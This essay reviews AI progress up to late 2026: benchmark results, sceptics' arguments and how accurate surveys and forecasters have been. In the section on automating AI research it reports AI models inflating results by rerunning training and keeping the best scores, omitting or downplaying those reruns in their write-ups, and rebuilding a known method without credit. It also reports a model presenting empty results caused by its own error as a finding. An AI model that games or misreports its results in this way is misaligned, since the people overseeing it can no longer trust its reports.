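Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, is the clearest example of the rising cost of pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said it had used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and was slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Within two months of the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service.

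In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone can think AGI needs a new idea and still expect rapid progress for years, so the survey doesn't show that respondents thought AI had hit a wall, although headlines presented it that way. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a "current approach". OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months earlier, so some may have been thinking only of pretraining.

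### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 after more than a year of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. The system that chose which version of the model answered each question malfunctioned on the first day. OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o because so many people missed it. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

But GPT-5 was not a test of larger pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, because additional reasoning training offered better value. Progress did not slow afterwards either. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later.

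First impressions of a new model may also be a poor guide to progress, because everyday requests no longer show much difference between models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 only on long, complex or difficult tasks, which most people rarely give it.

### How progress continued

Developers found three other ways to turn computing power into ability.

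In reasoning training, a model attempts many problems and writes out its working, and a program checks the answers. Training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. This teaches models to break up a problem, notice mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way.

Developers also let a model use more computation on each answer, for example by attempting a problem many times. If a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 99% (1 minus 0.8 to the power 20). The model may still choose a wrong answer if there is no reliable way to check them, so extra computation helps most in mathematics and coding, where solutions can often be checked.

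This is expensive too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model's highest setting takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on the company's tests. It scores 65, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models, but writes nearly four times as much text as the median model.

Agents are the third way. An agent is a model inside software that lets it use tools, see the results, hand parts of the work to other agents and carry on, sometimes for days. It can therefore recover from problems that couldn't be anticipated in a single answer. In one experiment, an agent found that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and fixed the fault.

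### Where the benchmarks stand

| Measure | Earlier level | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Slay the Spire, a strategy video game | Best models struggled to win (spring 2026) | Over 90% of runs won at base difficulty (October 2026) |

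The best ECI score rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5's disappointing launch, compared with 20 points in the 14 months before it. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gives the best score as 174, and the group found soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. Small differences mean little, because Epoch recalculates the scores as new results come in. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which also reports the Slay the Spire results.

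When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar games. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, while the ARC Prize organisation measured 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same set-up. Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

FrontierMath once showed how far AI was from research mathematics, but it is now a less informative measure of the best models. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematics-only version of the ECI, and Epoch now also tests models on unsolved problems. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

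### Which claims about a wall were right?

The claim about cost is correct, but it doesn't mean that AI of a given ability gets more expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5, a far weaker model, cost about nine times as much for input and almost four times as much for output.

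The claim that pretraining alone won't produce AGI has held up so far, but nobody has tested it properly. All the leading labs added reasoning training and agents, perhaps because they were running short of text for pretraining or because the alternatives were cheaper. Neither reason shows that a vastly larger pretrained model would fail, though the labs' choices suggest that they don't consider it a practical route. The 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey will be wrong if methods like today's reach AGI, unless "current approaches" meant only pretraining.

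The claim that AI progress was about to stall was wrong in 2022, in 2024 and twice in 2025. This record is a reason to doubt the next such claim, especially if it is based on one disappointing product. Progress could still slow for a different reason, such as a shortage of chips or money.

### Legg's three weaknesses, a year later

In a December 2025 interview with Google DeepMind, Legg named learning over time, visual reasoning and reliability as AI's main weaknesses. He saw no fundamental blockers to fixing any of them and expected developers to do so "over a number of years". He also mentioned a long tail of other cognitive tasks on which AI was still worse than people.

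Learning on the job is the weakness that has changed least. A model normally stops learning when its training ends. It can read notes or earlier conversations, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, as much as someone would hear in ten working days of continuous speech. For anything longer, it must rely on notes or searches. Legg suggests storing new experience in something like human episodic memory and gradually training it back into the model, which would require changes to the model's design as well as more data.

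The ARC-AGI-3 results show that AI can learn the rules of a new game during a session. GPT-6 Astra did far better when software preserved its reasoning between requests, so part of its apparent weakness came from losing that reasoning. But a game is far shorter than a job, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether practice makes the AI better months later.

Visual reasoning has probably improved the most. Legg mentioned failures in comparing the sizes of cars at different distances and in counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He expected training on suitable data to fix these. Anthropic lists vision among Fable 5.2's improvements, and high scores on ARC-AGI-3 require reasoning about shapes and positions. But its games use simple coloured grids, so the scores are weak evidence about how well models handle perspective in photographs. Researchers could settle the matter cheaply by giving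 the newest models and a sample of people several hundred questions like Legg's.

Reliability has improved on short tasks but remains a problem on long ones. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that simple errors and invented facts no longer account for most of the remaining gaps. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

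In one test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden, into an enjoyable website. Fable read Auden's published scholarship, annotated the poems and checked its claims against the sources, and neither Mollick nor other AIs found a major error. But the first version was a dull 15-week course, and the second was a childish game with bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick complaining, but hadn't noticed either one itself. Mollick isn't sure whether the AI lacked taste or was poorly instructed.

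### Can AI invent a new training method?

Research is a hard test of judgement because doing it well requires choosing what to try and recognising when an attempt has failed. It also matters to the 2027 forecasts, which depend on AI taking over AI research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment that asked AI to match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished training too early to have seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

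Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol reusing known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

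Newer models did better, but the answer was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the SDPO paper, so carrying out the idea well was difficult too.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIs, since Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try do not. It would be fairer to compare the AIs with several good researchers given the same chips and the same starting point. One invention is also a small sample. The inflated write-ups are a more serious problem than the low scores, because a researcher whose attempts fail is still useful if they report the results honestly.

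### Can AI write a good research paper?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a broader kind of research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differs from the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question in a paper of its own, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed the result.

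Each agent had $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get reviews from AI tools.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1. The reviewers found the experiments badly justified and the writing almost impossible to follow. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

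Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring problems:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They tested reasonable hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats, without redesigning the experiments. In about 15 rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance.
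- They rarely abandoned a bad approach. Both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.
- They managed resources badly. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget.
- They ignored instructions, including a nine-page limit that both papers broke.

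The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents almost without help. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, whereas Epoch did. The agents in the Kirgis study abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One reason for the difference may be that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, which gave them something to inflate.

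The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, but the agents left time and money unused, which suggests that the deadline wasn't the main obstacle. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them. Neither test included the models of late 2026.

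Review by experts who know the exact question still has an advantage over submitting AI papers to conferences, where acceptance involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many AI papers and mention only those accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

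Failing to write a good NeurIPS paper is irrelevant to Legg's minimal AGI, because most people couldn't write one either. But people can typically keep to a page limit and judge how much time is left, so failures at these tasks are the kind that a hostile team would look for in the second phase of Legg's test.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Epoch also tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

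The requirements that AI misses may be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it is two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. A model must also meet every requirement to complete a task perfectly. If each task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 93% of the time would complete only about half of its tasks perfectly.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models it was testing.

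In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. A model can therefore set benchmark records without producing fully acceptable work.

The gap may close unevenly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the original test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If many tasks are just short of the standard, a modest improvement could quickly make a lot of work automatable, but the average score doesn't show how many tasks are that close.

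### What the leading sceptics think

The best-known sceptics disagree with one another about what is missing, and some of their past predictions have failed.

Gary Marcus still thinks AI needs symbolic reasoning and structured knowledge of how the world works. He told Communications of the ACM that combining neural networks with symbolic systems would be only part of the solution. His bet with Miles Brundage is a better test of his judgement than arguments about what "wall" meant. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet that AI wouldn't pass their ten-task test by the end of 2027. He will pay $2,000 if he loses and receive $20,000 if he wins, so Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

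Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Soon afterwards, language models could correctly answer questions about such situations.

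LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*) to the power *n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. The formula is right, but reasoning models can notice and correct their errors, so a wrong step need not ruin the rest of the answer. Their success on long proofs rules out the simple version of the argument. The agents in the Kirgis study did sometimes persist with a bad early decision, so a weaker version still holds for mistakes that an AI doesn't recognise.

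François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has changed his mind the most. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years, partly by drawing everyone into language models. After o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, he acknowledged a surprising and important advance, and in 2025 he shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five. He still wants AI to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. He would consider AGI achieved when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which is close to the second phase of Legg's test. By that standard, high scores on ARC-AGI-3 matter less than whether Chollet's team can build another test that is easy for people but hard for AI.

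Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well enough to work as employees. His time at Tesla taught him that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. AI may now do some of that work. In 2026 Karpathy released Autoresearch, which lets an agent run repeated experiments on the training code of a small model. This automates the measurable part of research, but the problems with judgement remain. If AGI arrives in 2028, his estimate will have been about seven years too late.

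Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the Kirgis study, doubt that AI will cause explosive progress. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they accept that AI can speed up work with measurable goals, such as making models more efficient. But they expect other bottlenecks, including computing power, data from real-world experiments and problems nobody has noticed yet.

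Kapoor and Narayanan rely on Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes 80% of research a hundred times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100)). This is a strong argument against assuming a hundredfold speed-up, but a weaker one against a forecast of 2027 or 2028, since research at almost five times the old speed would still bring AGI much closer. The bottleneck can also shrink if AI gets better at research judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't yet know how quickly that will happen, or whether open-ended research is essential for AI to improve itself. They also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and want people who disagree with them to join future studies.

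### Responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) tries to separate reasonable doubts about AI from outdated ones. Responsible sceptics, as he describes them, accept that AI is advancing rapidly. They don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human thought depends on something machines can never reproduce. But they doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards.

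Part of this doubt does not depend on technical evidence. Williams thinks predictions of such large and fast changes need extraordinary evidence because the changes would be unprecedented. This standard is reasonable for claims about superintelligence, but it applies less to minimal AGI, which by Legg's definition might not transform the world immediately.

Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive, so they have to accept that the people predicting superintelligence may be right. In Williams's view, even the best arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven or less dramatic, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

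The same uncertainty applies in the other direction. Mowshowitz, who takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously, warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates a lot, and that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is a bad plan. AI's weaknesses in learning and judgement could easily delay minimal AGI beyond 2028. They give much less support to a date in the 2040s, because AI would have to stay poor at both for another 15 years despite developers working hard to improve it.

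## How accurate have surveys, superforecasters and forecasting teams been?

No forecast of AGI has yet come true, so today's forecasters have a track record only on nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Since 2021, most have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, with the largest errors in mathematics. They were more accurate about the wider economy, which has changed little so far, as most of them expected.

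### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for four months. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

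By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

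Most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks, so the overall result obscures a large error on those that were. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
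|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. However, the four errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on every row.

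Experts may also have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen. They predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology.

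Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change therefore score well in most tournaments. This habit may have earned superforecasters part of their reputation, but it works badly for a technology that is improving quickly.

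The tournament also included a question, still open, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two earlier contests about AI

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had seen similar errors in forecasts he commissioned in 2021 of future scores on MATH and other benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that the actual scores fell in the far right tail of the predictions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

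Machine learning researchers' forecasts were more accurate in the second year, but superforecasters' were still too low. In mid-2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following summer. The true score was at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, both near the middle of his range. That is only two questions, but it suggests that people who knew the field could correct the error once they had seen it.

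Metaculus ran a broader contest, the AI Progress Tournament, commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2019. Its 111 questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each true value fell within the crowd's predicted distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, about half of the true values should fall in the upper half of its distributions.

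Over all 69 questions, the crowd's errors cancelled out, because it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but that could be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that the tournament can support the broad conclusion its results suggest, that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. One computing measure was a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers in any six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

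Accuracy was generally poor. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average log score, which is zero for a flat guess and higher for better forecasts, was 0.7, compared with about 2.2 for similar questions across the whole site. Forecasts due in two years were no worse than those due in under one, which is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AGI by 2028, though two years is still a short horizon.

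### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were mostly junior and very bullish, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI then compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
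|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
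| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the measures have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The combined FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly by luck. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other. Still, neither error was large by the standards of 2022.

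On Cybench, some respondents considered how hard the tasks were but not how fast scores were rising. Others expected labs to keep quiet about high scores, because high scores would suggest that their models could carry out real attacks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, which is unusual for a benchmark. Respondents correctly thought labs were training hard for that test, but scores still did not reach 88%.

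The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, a forecast of tripling would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. The respondents, who were bullish on AI and worried about these risks, gave median probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

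### The LEAP panel

The institute's LEAP panel began forecasting in 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it that August and later scored his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

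| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
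| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest's respondents had expected FrontierMath to reach 40% by the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast several months later than they did and still gave only 32% for a year after that, and most of the panel gave less. The AI Digest's readers may have followed AI more closely than the average panellist, or they may just have been more bullish in a period when bullish forecasts were more accurate.

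Todd wrote in October 2026, so the record may look more one-sided than it will at the end of the year. A forecast for the end of December can be clearly too low by the summer, but it can't be confirmed as too high until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 could still prove too high. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts will remain too low, because the record score on a fixed test can't fall.

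By Todd's own scoring, three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his stated range and two were much too low.

### The forecasts about mathematics

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that AI had maybe an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

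In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this showed little new ability, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one of the five had been harder, the same AI models might have won silver, and the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 would have looked better. This kind of luck is a reason to judge forecasters on many questions.

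In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, after 21 months instead of the predicted 29 years or so, a delay ratio of roughly 0.06. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so luck doesn't explain the miss.

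A median of 2054 is compatible with researchers having thought 2026 possible. If they had believed the chance was the same every year, a median 29 years away would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. Still, few forecasts by large groups of experts have missed by so much.

Researchers in this survey worked in the field and so knew something of recent progress, but most had probably never considered the question before, since publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't require any view about open problems in mathematics. Researchers' accuracy is also hard to track from one survey to the next. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 21% of those invited replied in 2016 and 17% in 2022, and only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before.

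Todd had thought much more about AI progress but did little better. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having new ideas.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but a single success is weak evidence of skill. Many prominent people make bold predictions about AI, so someone has usually predicted even a surprising result.

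### Why forecasts of benchmarks ran low

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Todd explains that on the early part of the curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had not fully appreciated this when he made his first forecasts.

The effect is easier to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose an AI's odds of solving a problem grow sixfold every year. A score of 2% rises to 11% after one year, 42% after two and 82% after three. After the first year, a forecaster who expected another nine-point rise would predict 20% for the second, less than half the actual score.

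FrontierMath fits this pattern fairly well. The odds implied by its scores rose about 34-fold between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026, when the score rose from 40% to 94%. A forecaster who thought in odds would have found that jump much less surprising.

Todd's other mistake was to hedge between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one. A time horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, but only 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. If the faster trend continues, a forecast midway between these figures is 30% too low after one year. Hedging was reasonable given the evidence available, and would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Todd says he had corrected both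 mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

The choice of benchmark may also affect forecasting accuracy. Researchers tend to write a new test when the old one has become too easy for models, and labs then work to raise their scores on it. Forecasters who considered only how hard the questions looked, as some did with Cybench, didn't account for how much effort labs would put into solving them.

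None of these explanations applies straightforwardly to minimal AGI, because the last ability AI needs to reach it could be one that no popular benchmark measures.

### Do the most accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner?

So far, the people who did best on short-term questions don't agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion.

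In a more direct check, Epoch AI compared AI Digest survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for the five benchmarks were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland have long disagreed about AGI, mainly over how much benchmarks matter. Two people can forecast the same test scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A good record on benchmarks is therefore only a modest reason to trust someone's date for AGI, though it is a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast.

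### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, is unusually easy to check because it describes AI progress month by month, with numbers. The team grades it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If AI takes 16 months to make the progress that the scenario fits into 12, it is moving at 75% of the scenario's speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% in February 2026 and later raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. The February grades varied a great deal from one measure to another:

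- On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, when the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
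- METR's 80% time horizons were almost exactly on pace with the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

The overall percentage depends on how the team combines these results. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures. It also graded its own predictions, and some of the answers it graded them against, such as how much AI speeds up research, were its own estimates.

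The scenario's predictions about politics and security have been less accurate. It predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of this. They also judge that Anthropic and OpenAI are less secure than the scenario's fictional lab. The scenario's prediction that coding would be automated in early 2026 looked accurate, as did its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind. One analysis put the gap at about four months, although the team suspects it is larger.

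Progress was 75% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the scenario was still far closer than most forecasts from early 2025. The comparison also somewhat favors the scenario's critics, because the scenario described the path the team thought most likely, and the most likely date was earlier than the team's medians.

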